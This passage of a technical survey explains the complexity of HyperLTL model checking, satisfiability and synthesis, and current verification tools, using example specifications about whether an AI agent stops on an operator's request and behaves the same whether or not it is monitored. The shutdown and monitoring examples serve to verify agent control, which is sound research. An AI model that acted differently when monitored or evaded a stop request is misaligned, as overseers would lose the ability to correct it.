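A verifier for E can avoid writing out all 6 × 10^49 states of the complement by testing language inclusion instead, a method Finkbeiner describes. After step 3, the projected automaton accepts exactly the sequences that have a partner, so E holds if and only if the automaton accepts every trace of the model. To refute inclusion, a nondeterministic machine can guess a trace one state at a time and update the set of candidates at each step. As in LTL model checking, it looks for a loop and keeps only a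 few search states in memory.

For E and a model with 64 states, one search state fits in 172 bits, with 166 for the set of candidates and their marks and 6 for the state of π. For any fixed formula with one alternation and a model with N states, a search state takes a polynomial number of bits, roughly N log N if the formula has one inner quantifier. By Savitch's theorem, an ordinary computer also needs only polynomial memory, so the problem is in PSPACE. The search can still take exponential time because there can be exponentially many sets.

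Building the complement only as needed saves only one exponential of memory. In the stronger version of E, the candidates for π' contain sets of candidates for π''. The verifier can avoid listing every set of candidates for π', but it has to store one such set in full, and that set may contain 2^70 candidates.

### The theorems

The table lists the memory needed for HyperLTL formulas with k alternations. The two middle columns are for explicit models. The last column replaces the number of states with 2^n, where n is the number of variables in a succinct model.

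| Alternations | System complexity (fixed formula) | Formula complexity (fixed model) | Succinct model, fixed formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 0 | NL-complete | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| k = 1 | PSPACE-complete | EXPSPACE-complete | in EXPSPACE |
| k = 2 | EXPSPACE-complete | 2-EXPSPACE-complete | in 2-EXPSPACE |
| any fixed k ≥ 1 | (k − 1)-EXPSPACE-complete | k-EXPSPACE-complete | in k-EXPSPACE |

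The first row is the result for self-composition by Finkbeiner and colleagues, who also proved the upper bounds for every k. Clarkson and colleagues had shown in 2014 that a single alternation makes the problem PSPACE-hard in the size of the model. Finkbeiner credits the general bound on system complexity to Markus Rabe's 2016 work. The bounds are lower for models without loops.

Formula complexity is one exponential higher than system complexity because the algorithm first builds an automaton for the part of the formula after the quantifiers. This automaton can have exponentially many states in the length of the formula, even before the first complementation. The model is only added in step 2, through a product that is polynomial in the model's size.

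The original papers count alternations in different ways, so readers who compare these theorems with them need to check each paper's definition. In the 2014 paper by Clarkson and colleagues, every "until" adds an alternation. "Always" and "eventually" are abbreviations for formulas with "until", so they count too. E therefore has more than one alternation, and the theorem gives it a higher bound than necessary. Clarkson and colleagues point out that the usual translation from LTL to automata can handle "until" without the extra exponential. The 2015 definition counts a temporal operator only in certain cases where a quantifier appears inside it, which never happens in HyperLTL. An earlier version of the theory by Finkbeiner, Rabe and Sánchez (2013) starts counting at 1, so a formula with only "for all" quantifiers has alternation depth 1 instead of 0.

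In 2014, Clarkson and colleagues knew of no security policy with more than one alternation. They quoted the logician Hartley Rogers, who thought that people struggle to understand more than four or five. The stronger version of E suggests that specifications about an operator's influence may well need two.

### Why E is hard for every algorithm

Lower bounds show that no other algorithm can do much better than this one in the worst case. The hardness of E is enough to show this for one alternation.

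For any nondeterministic automaton that accepts a sequence of outside events if it can run forever on that sequence, we can build a model with two parts. The model starts in a common initial state and then enters one of them. In part A, events can occur in any order and the agent never stops. In part B, the agent has stopped from position 1 on, and the model simulates the automaton, so only sequences that the automaton accepts can occur.

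Every trace through B has a partner in A, since A allows all sequences of events. Any partner of a trace through A must be in B, because the agent never stops on a trace through A. Such a partner exists exactly when the automaton accepts the trace's sequence of events. So E is true of this model if and only if the automaton accepts every sequence.

Deciding whether a nondeterministic automaton accepts every word is PSPACE-complete. The model is only slightly larger than the automaton, so checking E is PSPACE-hard even though the formula is fixed, whereas checking U is in NL for explicit models. Both formulas are about a line long and compare two traces, but E has one "there exists" where U has "for all".

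### Encoding huge computations in a two-state model

For more alternations, Clarkson and colleagues use quantified propositional temporal logic (QPTL), which adds quantifiers over propositions to LTL. In QPTL, ∃x means there is some way to choose whether x is true at each moment. A. Prasad Sistla, Moshe Vardi and Pierre Wolper proved in 1987 that satisfiability is k-EXPSPACE-complete for QPTL formulas with k alternations and all their quantifiers at the front.

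To turn this into a HyperLTL problem, the proof uses a model with two states and one proposition p. p is false in the initial state and true in the other, and each state can lead to itself or to the other. The model can therefore produce every sequence of truth values from position 1 on, and each trace represents one choice of values for a quantified proposition.

The 2013 paper by Finkbeiner and colleagues spells out the translation. It replaces each quantifier over a proposition with a quantifier over traces, and each occurrence of the proposition with p on the corresponding trace. Since p is always false at position 0, the translated formula reads all values one position later, using LTL's "next" operator X. For example, the QPTL formula

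∀x∃y. G(x ↔ ¬y)

means that every sequence of truth values has an opposite. Its translation is:

∀π∃π'. X G(p_π ↔ ¬p_π')

The translation keeps the order and kind of the quantifiers, so k stays the same. The QPTL formula is satisfiable exactly when its translation holds in the two-state model. A fast algorithm for HyperLTL model checking would therefore give a fast algorithm for QPTL satisfiability.

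QPTL is so hard because a short formula can describe a computation with an enormous memory. The formula requires that there is a sequence listing the whole contents of a machine's memory at step 0, then at step 1, and so on, and that each step follows correctly from the one before. If the memory has N cells, the previous contents of a cell are N positions back in the sequence. The formula therefore has to pick out pairs of positions exactly N apart, and it has to stay short even if N is huge.

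A technique from Larry Stockmeyer's work in the 1970s uses short distances to define longer ones. Suppose a formula can already pick out positions that are two apart. It can then describe a counter that goes through all the two-bit numbers, with the lowest bit first:

00 10 01 11

The formula checks the counter by comparing each bit with the one two positions later. The bit must change exactly when all the lower bits of the same number are 1. The formula also requires the counter to start at 00 and end at 11. The whole counter is eight positions long, so the formula can now measure a distance of eight.

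With a distance of eight, it can check a counter that goes through all 256 eight-bit numbers, which takes up 8 × 256 = 2,048 positions. With a distance of 2,048, the next counter takes up 2,048 × 2^2,048 positions, or about 7 × 10^619. In general, a distance of N leads to a distance of N × 2^N.

Each longer distance requires one more alternation. The formula requires that there exist a counter such that, for all pairs of positions, if the pair is at the shorter distance, then its bits are correct. The definition of the shorter distance starts with "there exists", but being in the "if" part effectively negates it, so this first "there exists" becomes "for all". It merges with the "for all" already in front of it, so the number of alternations rises by only one.

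A formula with k alternations can thus describe a machine whose memory size is a tower of k exponentials. By the space hierarchy theorem, no algorithm with substantially less memory can decide, for every such machine, whether it accepts its input.

For the bound on system complexity, the formula must stay fixed while the model grows, so the shortest distance comes from the model, which contains a line of n states. The formula can use this line to measure a distance of n and build longer distances from it. Because there is no growing formula to add another exponential, the result is a tower of k − 1 exponentials. This also implies that each additional alternation lets HyperLTL express conditions on models that no formula with fewer alternations can express.

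If there is no limit on the number of alternations, HyperLTL model checking is TOWER-complete, even for the fixed two-state model. The height of the tower depends only on the formula. Adding an alternation to the specification can add a level, whereas enlarging the model only increases the number at the top.

### What succinct models add

On succinct models, U stays in PSPACE, along with I and T. Checking E takes memory polynomial in the number of states, which can reach 2^n. A polynomial in 2^n is exponential in n, so E is in EXPSPACE.

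The next table gives the number of bits that one search state can take if every setting of the variables is a possible state.

| Specification | Alternations | 6 variables | 100 variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0 | 6 | 100 |
| T | 0 | 7 | 101 |
| U | 0 | 13 | 201 |
| E | 1 | 172 | 3.3 × 10^30 |
| Stronger version of E | 2 | 1.2 × 10^21 | a number with about 4 × 10^29 digits |

For I, T and U, each search state is tiny, and the difficulty is how many there are. For E, even a single search state may be too large for any computer to store. A tool may be able to compress the sets of candidates, as BDDs compress sets of states, but not in every case.

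The lower bounds in these papers are for explicit models, and the complexity table in Finkbeiner's survey has no column for succinct ones, but matching lower bounds for succinct models follow from known results. If the formula is part of the input, they follow immediately because the two-state model is also a succinct model with one variable. Checking formulas with k alternations on succinct models is then k-EXPSPACE-complete.

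The construction with parts A and B shows that E is still hard if the formula is fixed. A succinct model can simulate an automaton with exponentially many states if the automaton has a short description. In 1972 Albert Meyer and Larry Stockmeyer proved that deciding whether a regular expression with a squaring operator matches every word takes exponential memory. Such an expression briefly describes an automaton that can be exponentially larger. Checking E on succinct models is therefore EXPSPACE-complete. For larger k, a succinct model can use a binary counter with n variables to produce a line of 2^n states, which also raises the lower bound for fixed formulas by one exponential.

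This affects what a guaranteed-safe AI project could gain from better algorithms, since its world models would have to be succinct. If P equaled PSPACE, polynomial-time algorithms would exist for checking I, T and U on every succinct model. There could still be none for E, because it is EXPSPACE-complete.

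## What changes when models have probabilities, unsynchronised traces or infinitely many states?

The bounds for HyperLTL assume that each transition is simply possible or impossible, that formulas compare traces at the same position, and that the model is finite. Many systems do not fit these assumptions. A channel may lose one message in ten, one run may be slower than another, and a program may store numbers of any size. Some of these changes make verification only moderately harder, while others make it undecidable, meaning that no algorithm works in every case.

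### The probability that a trace property holds

In a Markov chain, each state has a fixed probability of moving to each of its successors. A Markov decision process (MDP) also contains choices without fixed probabilities, such as an agent's decisions or the order in which parallel processes run. Each state has one or more actions, and each action has its own probabilities for the next state. A scheduler is a rule for choosing actions, and the choice can depend on the past and can be random. Under any scheduler, an LTL formula has a definite probability of being true.

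Suppose the operator keeps requesting a stop until the agent stops, and each request gets through with probability 0.9. T is false in the ordinary sense, because the model has a trace on which every request gets lost. But the probability of losing the first k requests is 0.1^k, so this trace has probability 0, and T holds with probability 1. If the operator can make only one request and the agent chooses between this channel and one that works half the time, the probability of a stop is between 0.5 and 0.9, depending on the scheduler.

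In *The Complexity of Probabilistic Verification*, Courcoubetis and Yannakakis (1995) analysed the complexity of checking LTL formulas on Markov chains and MDPs. On a Markov chain, checking that a formula holds with probability 1 is PSPACE-complete, as in ordinary LTL model checking, and takes time linear in the chain and exponential in the formula. Calculating the exact probability takes time polynomial in the chain. On an MDP, checking that the formula holds with probability 1 under every scheduler takes time quadratic in the model and doubly exponential in the formula, and they proved that no algorithm can avoid the second exponential.

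Their theorem for MDPs covers only probability 1, but computing the highest or lowest probability over all schedulers has a similar bound. Once a verifier has a deterministic automaton for the formula, it can build the product with the MDP and find the best scheduler by linear programming, in time polynomial in the product's size. *Lazy Probabilistic Model Checking without Determinisation* (2013) gives the complexity of LTL model checking on MDPs as 2EXPTIME-complete.

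As with ATL*, the second exponential comes from removing the automaton's guesses. Suppose a model tosses a fair coin at position 1, and an automaton guesses the result at position 0. One of the two possible guesses is always right, so the automaton accepts every trace and the true probability is 1. But in the product of the model and the automaton, the guess is made before the toss and is right only half the time, so calculating the probability there gives 0.5. For questions about probability 1, Courcoubetis and Yannakakis found that the automaton only has to stop guessing once it reaches an accepting state, but the conversion is still exponential.

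A weaker specification language sometimes makes verification easier. *Two Variable vs. Linear Temporal Logic in Model Checking and Games* (2013) considers formulas that describe the order of events using only two variables for positions. Checking that such a formula holds with probability 1 under every scheduler is co-NP-complete, or as hard as checking that a Boolean formula is always true. But checking that some scheduler achieves probability 1 is still 2EXPTIME-complete.

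For a fixed formula, checking an explicit MDP takes polynomial time. A succinct MDP with n variables can have 2^n states, so the same algorithm takes time exponential in n.

### Comparing probabilities across schedulers

A designer might want the agent to stop with the same probability whether or not it is monitored. This is a probabilistic hyperproperty because it compares probabilities from two sets of runs. *HyperPCTL* (2018) introduced a logic for such comparisons on Markov chains and an algorithm for model checking it. *Probabilistic Hyperproperties with Nondeterminism* (Ábrahám, Bartocci and colleagues, 2020) extended the logic to MDPs by adding quantifiers over schedulers, and proved that model checking the extended logic is undecidable in general.

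One of their examples shows why schedulers are hard to handle. In stop-request terms, suppose the agent can choose at every step to stop permanently or keep running, and we want a scheduler under which it stops with probability exactly 0.5. Always choosing to stop gives 1, and never choosing to stop gives 0. Tossing a coin at every step also gives 1, because the agent almost surely stops eventually. To get 0.5, the scheduler has to toss the coin once and remember the result.

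A verifier that only needs the highest or lowest probability of reaching a state can ignore such schedulers, because some scheduler without memory or randomness always achieves that value. A verifier for HyperPCTL has to consider all of them, and there are infinitely many. Dimitrova, Finkbeiner and Torfah (2020) independently proved in *Probabilistic Hyperproperties of Markov Decision Processes* that a second logic, PHL, is also undecidable, and they gave methods that can prove or refute some of its formulas.

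Checking a model against a HyperPCTL formula becomes decidable if the formula has a single "for all schedulers" quantifier and one bound on one probability. It is also decidable if schedulers may not use memory or randomness, because a finite model has finitely many such schedulers. With this restriction, checking a formula with one scheduler quantifier is NP-complete in the number of states for "there exists" and coNP-complete for "for all". However, a verifier with this restriction would report that no scheduler makes the agent stop with probability 0.5, which is wrong if the real agent can toss a coin and remember the result.

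*Tractable Hyperproperties for MDPs* (Gerlach, Winkler and colleagues, 2026) keeps the full range of schedulers and restricts the formulas instead. Its relational properties compare the probabilities of separate events, such as reaching a stop from a monitored initial state and from an unmonitored one. The verifier can calculate each probability on the original model, without self-composition. This class excludes the requirement that two runs almost certainly visit a given state at the same moments, because that requirement compares the runs step by step.

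John von Neumann's method for getting a fair coin from a biased one shows how the algorithm works. The method tosses the coin twice, returns the first result if the two differ, and otherwise tries again. Suppose the probability of 0 can vary between 0.59 and 0.61 from toss to toss. The verifier assigns a reward of 1 for the pair 01 and −1 for the pair 10, so the expected reward is the difference between their probabilities. It then calculates, in polynomial time, the highest and lowest expected reward over all schedulers. A scheduler that always uses 0.61 for the first toss and 0.59 for the second ends with 01 about 52.1% of the time and 10 about 47.9%. The two probabilities are therefore not always equal, but Gerlach and colleagues' tool verified that they never differ by more than 0.1.

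To make two probabilities exactly equal, the algorithm can choose at random between a scheduler that makes the first probability larger than the second and one that makes it smaller. This requires memory and randomness, and Gerlach and colleagues prove that checking several kinds of equality becomes NP-hard for schedulers with neither. The restriction that makes HyperPCTL decidable therefore makes some of these simpler questions harder.

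| Question about an MDP | Complexity |
|---|---|
| Does an LTL formula hold with probability 1 under every scheduler? | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| Can one scheduler reach m different targets with equal probability? | PSPACE-hard, in EXPTIME |
| Can m schedulers, one for each target, reach their targets with equal probability? | in P |
| Does a HyperPCTL formula with one scheduler quantifier hold, if schedulers have no memory or randomness? | NP- or coNP-complete in the number of states |
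| Does an arbitrary HyperPCTL formula hold? | undecidable |

A single scheduler for m targets may have to remember which of them it has already reached, and there are 2^m possibilities. This matters little when there are few targets. On benchmarks that fit both approaches, Gerlach and colleagues' tool was orders of magnitude faster than tools for the more general logics.

### Traces that run at different speeds

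HyperLTL reads all traces in step, so it can treat two runs as different merely because one is slower. Suppose monitoring delays the agent by one moment:

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace x | c | c, a | c | c |
| Trace y | c | c, m | c, m, a | c, m |

The operator never requests a stop, and the agent takes its action exactly once on each trace. A model with these two traces violates U, because the agent acts at position 1 on x but not on y. An engineer who cares about what the agent does but not exactly when may want to accept this model. (If an observer with a clock is part of the problem, the delay matters and U is right to fail.)

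Three additions to HyperLTL can make the traces match:

- Stuttering makes time jump, on each trace, to the next position where a chosen formula changes its truth value. If the formula is a, time on x goes through positions 0, 1 and 2, and time on y through 0, 2 and 3. On both, a is false, then true, then false. After the last change, time advances one position at a time.
- A context lets time pass on some traces and freezes it on the others. A formula could advance y by one position and then compare the two traces in step.
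- A trajectory is a schedule that lists which traces advance at each step. A formula can require that some trajectory makes the traces match, or that every trajectory does. Here it is enough to advance only y in the first step and both traces from then on.

Probabilities, unsynchronised traces and infinitely many states all make model checking undecidable. Regaud and Zimmermann (2025), in *The Complexity of Generalized HyperLTL with Stuttering and Contexts*, proved that model checking HyperLTL with stuttering and contexts is equivalent to truth in second-order arithmetic, and that this holds even when only one of the two is added. Regaud and Zimmermann (2026), in *The Complexity of Asynchronous HyperLTL*, proved the same equivalence for HyperLTL with trajectories, whether the trajectories are quantified existentially or universally.

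Second-order arithmetic consists of statements about the natural numbers that use addition, multiplication and quantifiers over numbers and sets of numbers. Deciding which of these statements are true is far harder than deciding whether programs halt. The table lists several degrees of undecidability, from lowest to highest.

| Degree | The question |
|---|---|
| Σ⁰₁ | Is there a number with a property that a program can check? (For example, is there a step at which a given program halts?) |
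| Σ¹₁ | Is there a set of numbers with a property that first-order arithmetic can express? |
| Second-order arithmetic | Is a statement with any quantifiers over numbers and sets of numbers true? |
| Third-order arithmetic | The same, with quantifiers over sets of sets of numbers as well |

A program can eventually confirm every "yes" answer to a problem in Σ⁰₁ by trying one number after another, but no program can confirm every "yes" answer to a problem that is complete for one of the higher degrees.

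A finite model can lead to questions about all sets of numbers because it can have uncountably many traces, more than any infinite list could contain. For example, in a two-state model where p can be true or false at every position after the first, each trace corresponds to the set of positions where p is true, so "for all traces" means "for all sets of positions".

Ordinary HyperLTL already has these quantifiers, but it advances all traces together. Richard Büchi proved in 1962 that the theory of sets of numbers is decidable when the only arithmetic is "the next number". Contexts let a formula advance some traces while the others stay still, which is enough to express addition and multiplication. Suppose p is true exactly once on each of three traces, at position m on the first, n on the second and k on the third. To check that m + n = k, a formula can advance the first and third traces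 together until p is true on the first. It then freezes the first trace and advances the second and third together until p is true on the second. The third trace is now at position m + n, so p is true there exactly when m + n = k. Multiplication takes a longer construction.

The "simple" fragments of the logics with stuttering remain decidable and are TOWER-complete, like HyperLTL. Roughly, a simple formula uses the same stuttering rule for all the traces it compares, so a verifier can first reduce each trace to the positions where something changes and then compare the reduced traces in step. A version of U that moves from one change in r or a to the next is simple in this sense.

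### Common knowledge and sets of traces

In logics of knowledge, someone knows a fact if it is true on every trace that they cannot distinguish from the actual one. HyperLTL can express this with one more trace quantifier, and "the supervisor knows that the operator knows" with two more. Common knowledge between them requires that both know the fact, both know that both know it, and so on without end.

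Suppose the supervisor and the operator need common knowledge that the stop channel works. The check starts with a set containing only the actual trace and repeatedly adds every trace that either of them cannot distinguish from one already in the set. They have common knowledge if the channel works on every trace in the final set. Because the number of rounds can be arbitrarily large, no fixed list of trace quantifiers is enough to express common knowledge.

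Second-order HyperLTL solves this by adding quantifiers over sets of traces. A trace can represent a set of numbers, so a set of traces can represent a set of sets of numbers. Finkbeiner, Frenkel and Rohde (2026) report in *Complexity of Model Checking Second-Order Hyperproperties on Finite Structures* that earlier work showed model checking this logic is equivalent to truth in third-order arithmetic. However, they prove that it is decidable for models without loops.

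Common knowledge can be expressed using only sets that grow by a fixed rule, as in the example. The fragment restricted to such sets is still undecidable, but its complexity falls to Σ¹₁, and a verifier can sometimes get an answer by approximating the set. The two have common knowledge that the channel works if it works on every trace in a set that contains the true one, and they lack it if the channel fails on some trace in a subset of the true one. Otherwise the verifier needs a better approximation, and it may never find one that gives an answer.

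### Recursive programs and stacks

A program that calls itself needs a stack to remember where to return after each call. If the calls can nest without limit, the program has infinitely many states. A pushdown system models such a program as a finite set of control states plus a stack, where each step can read and change only the top. *Logics for Context-free Hyperproperties* (Kuske, Winter and Zimmermann, 2026) collects known results on these systems and adds new ones.

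LTL model checking, which considers one trace at a time, is decidable for pushdown systems, though EXPTIME-complete. HyperLTL model checking, which can compare traces, is undecidable for them even when formulas have just two "there exists" quantifiers, and by negation also when they have just two "for all" quantifiers, as in U. Self-composition only doubles the number of variables in a finite model, but it gives a pushdown system a second stack. Two stacks can simulate a Turing machine's tape, with one holding everything to the left of the head and the other everything to the right.

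One way to restore decidability is to compare only traces whose stacks grow and shrink at the same steps, so that the two copies of the system can share one stack. *Logics for Context-free Hyperproperties* cites a logic with this restriction. Model checking this logic on pushdown systems is TOWER-complete, as is model checking HyperLTL on finite models.

The specification can also have a stack, instead of the model. LTL cannot express that every call has a matching return when calls can be nested to any depth, but an automaton with a stack can check this. Kuske and colleagues define logics whose formulas consist of a list of trace quantifiers followed by such an automaton. If the automaton can use its stack freely, model checking is undecidable even for finite models and a single "for all" quantifier. With only "there exists" quantifiers, model checking takes at most exponential time.

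Model checking is easier for visibly pushdown automata, in which the input symbol determines whether the stack grows, shrinks or stays the same. Kuske and colleagues prove that the problem is decidable if changes in the stack's height depend only on the traces in the first block of quantifiers. If a later block can affect the height, the problem is undecidable even with only one quantifier alternation.

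The boundary between decidable and undecidable cases follows from the algorithm for HyperLTL, which deletes the inner traces from the automaton's input and then complements the result. If a deleted trace determined when the stack grows, the remaining input no longer does, and the automaton becomes an ordinary pushdown automaton, which no algorithm can complement in general. If the outer traces control the stack, the automaton stays visibly pushdown and the algorithm works as before, with one exponential blow-up for each complementation.

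### Why even invariants become undecidable

Even invariant checking becomes undecidable when a program has slightly more memory than one stack. Marvin Minsky showed in the 1960s that a program with two unbounded counters can simulate any Turing machine if it can add 1, subtract 1 and test for zero. "The program never reaches its halting state" is an invariant, so an algorithm that decided every invariant of such programs would solve the halting problem. Courcoubetis and Yannakakis call fully general algorithmic verification "hopeless" and therefore study finite-state programs.

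A search that explores a counter program's states in order of their distance from the start will eventually reach a violation of any false invariant. The search never ends if the invariant is true.

Inductive invariants can still prove particular cases. Suppose a counter starts at 0 and grows by 2 at each step. "The counter is even" holds at the start, and every step preserves it, so the counter never equals 7. These two checks cover infinitely many states. But no language of candidate invariants can include an inductive proof of every true invariant and also have checks that a computer can always complete. If one did, a program could try all candidates in turn while also searching for a reachable bad state. One of the two searches would always succeed, which would solve the halting problem.

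A real computer has finite memory, so its programs are in principle finite models. But 16 gigabytes is about 1.4 × 10^11 bits, which allows 2^(1.4 × 10^11) states, too many for finiteness to help a verifier much. Engineers often model integers and memory as unbounded because this makes proofs simpler, and accept that the verifier may not give an answer. It may also fail to give one for world models with unbounded quantities.

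### Checking that a specification is consistent

Before building a system, a designer may want to know whether any system could meet the whole specification. This is the satisfiability problem, which means deciding whether some nonempty set of traces makes a formula true. Finkbeiner and Hahn (2016), in *Deciding Hyperproperties*, give two uses for it: detecting contradictory requirements, such as a function that conflicts with a confidentiality policy, and checking whether one version of a policy implies another.

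| Quantifiers | Satisfiability |
|---|---|
| only "for all" | PSPACE-complete |
| only "there exists" | PSPACE-complete |
| "there exists", then "for all" (∃\*∀\*) | EXPSPACE-complete |
| the same, with a fixed limit on the number of "for all" quantifiers | PSPACE-complete |
| "for all", then "there exists" | undecidable |
| any | Σ¹₁-complete |

If all quantifiers are "for all", one trace is enough, because removing traces cannot make the formula false. The formula then reduces to an LTL formula about that trace. If all quantifiers are "there exists", a verifier can combine the required traces into one, as in self-composition.

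For ∃\*∀\* formulas, the set needs only the traces assigned to the "there exists" quantifiers, and the verifier can list every way of assigning those same traces to the "for all" quantifiers. Three traces and four "for all" quantifiers give 3^4 = 81 cases. The number of cases grows exponentially with the number of "for all" quantifiers, which explains the higher complexity.

This fragment covers comparisons between alternation-free policies. For example, observational determinism with "weak until" implies the version with "always". To confirm this, a verifier checks that no set of traces satisfies the first version and violates the second. Expressing the violation takes two "there exists" quantifiers and expressing the first version takes two "for all" quantifiers, so there are only four cases. Finkbeiner describes EAHyper, a tool that performs such checks by reducing them to LTL satisfiability.

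When "there exists" follows "for all", a formula can require an infinite set of traces. Suppose it requires q to be true exactly once on every trace, and that for every trace there is another on which q is true one position later. A trace with q at position 0 then requires one with q at position 1, which requires one with q at position 2, and so on. Such a set can encode an unlimited computation, with one step on each trace. Fortin, Kuijer and colleagues proved in *HyperLTL Satisfiability Is Highly Undecidable, HyperCTL\* Is Even Harder* (2025) that satisfiability for full HyperLTL is Σ¹₁-complete. No program can therefore confirm every consistent specification or detect every contradictory one.

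Quantifier alternations beyond the first do not make satisfiability harder, because an algorithm can turn any HyperLTL formula into one with a single alternation that is satisfiable exactly when the original is. In model checking, each alternation adds an exponential to the complexity. Satisfiability is harder than model checking for HyperLTL, but the extensions for traces at different speeds reverse this order. For the logic with stuttering and contexts, satisfiability is still Σ¹₁-complete, which is much easier than model checking. Every satisfiable formula of that logic is satisfied by some countable set of traces, whereas a given model may have uncountably many traces.

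Many consistent specifications have small examples that a search can find. I, T, U and E together contain a "for all" followed by a "there exists", so they are outside the decidable fragments, but two traces are enough to satisfy them. On both traces the channel always works, no outside events occur, the operator never requests anything and the agent never takes the action. The agent stops at position 1 on one trace and never stops on the other. The search succeeds quickly because the specification is weak, but it would never end on a contradictory specification.

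Finkbeiner also lists cases in which the form of the temporal part makes satisfiability easier to check. If the temporal part is a safety property, satisfiability is still undecidable, but a program can eventually detect every unsatisfiable formula. For some formulas that have one "for all" quantifier followed by any number of "there exists" quantifiers, and whose temporal part uses simple "eventually" conditions, the problem is only NP-complete.

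### Building a system from the specification

In synthesis, a program must construct a system that meets the specification. In the simplest version, any finite model will do. Because HyperLTL model checking is decidable, a program can check every finite model in turn and stop at the first that satisfies the formula. The search may never end, however, because there may be no such model. Regaud and Zimmermann (2026) list this problem as Σ⁰₁-complete, so no algorithm can always determine whether a suitable model exists.

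In reactive synthesis, the system must also respond correctly to every possible sequence of inputs. For LTL specifications this is a game between the system and its environment, and Amir Pnueli and Roni Rosner proved in 1989 that it is 2EXPTIME-complete. For HyperLTL it is undecidable, even if every quantifier is "for all". The following formula applies the idea of U twice:

∀π∀π'. ((a_π ↔ a_π') W ¬(r_π ↔ r_π')) ∧ ((s_π ↔ s_π') W ¬(e_π ↔ e_π'))

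The specification requires output a to depend only on the operator's requests and output s only on outside events. A system that satisfies this requirement behaves like two separate components with different inputs. If the specification also contains an LTL formula that the two outputs must satisfy together, the synthesis program has to find strategies for two cooperating players who see different things. Pnueli and Rosner proved in 1990 that this problem is undecidable, for much the same reason as in ATL with imperfect information. However, checking the same formula on a finished explicit model is in NL.

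Bernd Finkbeiner, Christopher Hahn and others showed in 2018 that reactive synthesis remains decidable for formulas with only "there exists" quantifiers, or with one "for all" at the end. For formulas with only "for all" quantifiers, their tool searches for systems up to a given size and for proofs that none exists.

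## How large a model can current HyperLTL tools check?

HyperLTL model checking is decidable for every finite model, but tools that can check any formula are fairly new. Beutner and Finkbeiner (2023) presented the first complete one, *AutoHyper*. Earlier tools were complete only for formulas whose quantifiers were all of one kind, except for a prototype that handled very small models. Engineers now have four methods for formulas that mix "for all" and "there exists", each with a different weakness.

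| Method | Tools | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Automata and inclusion checking | AutoHyper, OmegaHyper | has to list the model's states |
| Search to a fixed depth | HyperQB | seldom proves that a formula holds |
| Search for a lasso | HyperLasso | never proves that a ∀∃ formula holds |
| Strategy for choosing the partner | an extension of MCHyper | misses some formulas that hold and cannot refute any |

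### Automata and inclusion checking

AutoHyper removes the quantifiers from the inside out and complements an automaton at each alternation. For the outermost alternation, it can use an inclusion checker instead of complementing. To check E, for example, it builds an automaton that accepts the traces with a partner, then uses the inclusion checker to test whether this automaton accepts every trace of the model.

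In the worst case, inclusion checking takes as long as complementation, but it can often finish sooner because the checker builds sets of candidate partners only when the search reaches them and stops at the first trace without a partner. Some checkers also skip a set if they have already examined one of its subsets, because extra candidates only make it easier to find a partner.

With enough time and memory, AutoHyper can decide any HyperLTL formula on any finite model, but it first turns a succinct model into an explicit one, and in 2023 this kept the models small. Beutner and Finkbeiner checked generalized noninterference on a set of short programs with a 60-second limit, and the largest program they report had 291 states. Their largest model overall, a concurrent data structure called SNARK with a known bug, had 4,941 states and took 96 seconds to check.

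### Searching to a fixed depth

Bounded model checking checks only the first few steps of each trace. For an LTL formula, this becomes a SAT problem whose unknowns are the values of the variables during those steps. *Bounded Model Checking for Hyperproperties* (2020) extended this method to HyperLTL. Each trace gets its own set of unknowns, and the trace quantifiers become quantifiers over these sets. The result is a quantified Boolean formula (QBF), which a QBF solver can check without listing any states.

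The solver has no information about what happens after the last step, so the tool has to assume an outcome for every condition that is still open. A "true" verdict is reliable if the tool assumes that they all fail (the pessimistic assumption), and a "false" verdict is reliable if it assumes that they all succeed (the optimistic one). An "always" condition stays open at every depth, so this method can never prove generalized noninterference on a model that runs forever.

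Neither assumption gives a verdict on E for such a model. Under the pessimistic assumption, the requirement that outside events always agree fails at every depth. Under the optimistic assumption, every trace can be its own partner, because its events agree with themselves and the assumption leaves open a later difference in stopping.

Models that halt are an exception, because the solver can treat the last state as repeating. Hsu, Sánchez and colleagues (2023) developed loop conditions to try to detect loops in other models. According to *OmegaHyper* (Pacheco, 2026), these conditions work for formulas with one quantifier alternation followed by "always", and they require the tool to list the states of the model assigned to the "for all" quantifier.

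HyperQB, by Hsu, Rabizadeh and colleagues (2021), is the main tool of this kind. Its current version also uses SMT solvers, which extend SAT solving to arithmetic and other data types. In 2023 Beutner and Finkbeiner compared AutoHyper with an earlier version of HyperQB called HyperQube. HyperQube took 618 seconds on SNARK and was faster than AutoHyper on most of the Bakery protocol tests, where counterexamples are short. It also gave the wrong verdict on two of 13 benchmarks. AutoHyper revealed these errors because it could check the same formulas completely.

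### Searching for a lasso

HyperLasso (Cunha, Pacheco and Macedo, 2026) can refute formulas such as E on models that run forever. An SMT solver generates a candidate lasso-shaped infinite trace, and an ordinary LTL model checker then tests whether this trace has a partner. LTL is enough for this step because the first trace is fixed and only the partner is unknown.

In the four-state model from the complementation example, the solver can propose the lasso that stays in the initial state forever. The LTL model checker finds no trace without outside events on which the agent ever stops, so E is false. If HyperLasso finds no counterexample up to its depth limit, a longer one may still make E false.

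### Strategies and prophecy variables

In 2019 Norine Coenen and colleagues proposed treating a ∀∃ formula as a game. One player builds the first trace step by step, and the other responds with the next state of a partner trace. If the second player has a strategy that always satisfies the formula, every trace has a partner and the formula holds. A user who already knows a strategy can supply it, and checking it is no harder than checking an alternation-free formula such as U. A program can also search for a strategy, in time polynomial in the size of an explicit model but doubly exponential in the length of the formula.

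The method can fail even if every trace has a partner, because the second player sees only the past. In the earlier example, the correct branch at position 1 depended on an outside event at position 10, so the second player has no winning strategy.

A prophecy variable can help by giving the second player information about the future. In this example, the verifier adds a variable that is true at position 1 exactly if the event will occur at position 10. The second player only has to respond correctly when the prediction is correct, so it can use the variable to choose the matching branch. With suitable prophecy variables the method becomes complete, but someone has to find them. According to Beutner and Finkbeiner, automatic methods for finding them had handled only systems with up to 20 states.

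They also measured how often the strategy method fails without prophecies. On random models and formulas, the formula held in 61.1% of cases and the method verified it in 60.4%, so it missed about one true formula in 90. However, it was slower than the automata method, and its running time grew faster with model size, although the theoretical bounds suggest the opposite. The program they tested always built the whole game, which can have as many states as there are pairs of model states.

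### Where OmegaHyper saves states

OmegaHyper, Pacheco's reworked version of AutoHyper, uses the same algorithm but keeps the automata smaller. The paper's main example is a program that can leak a secret PIN.

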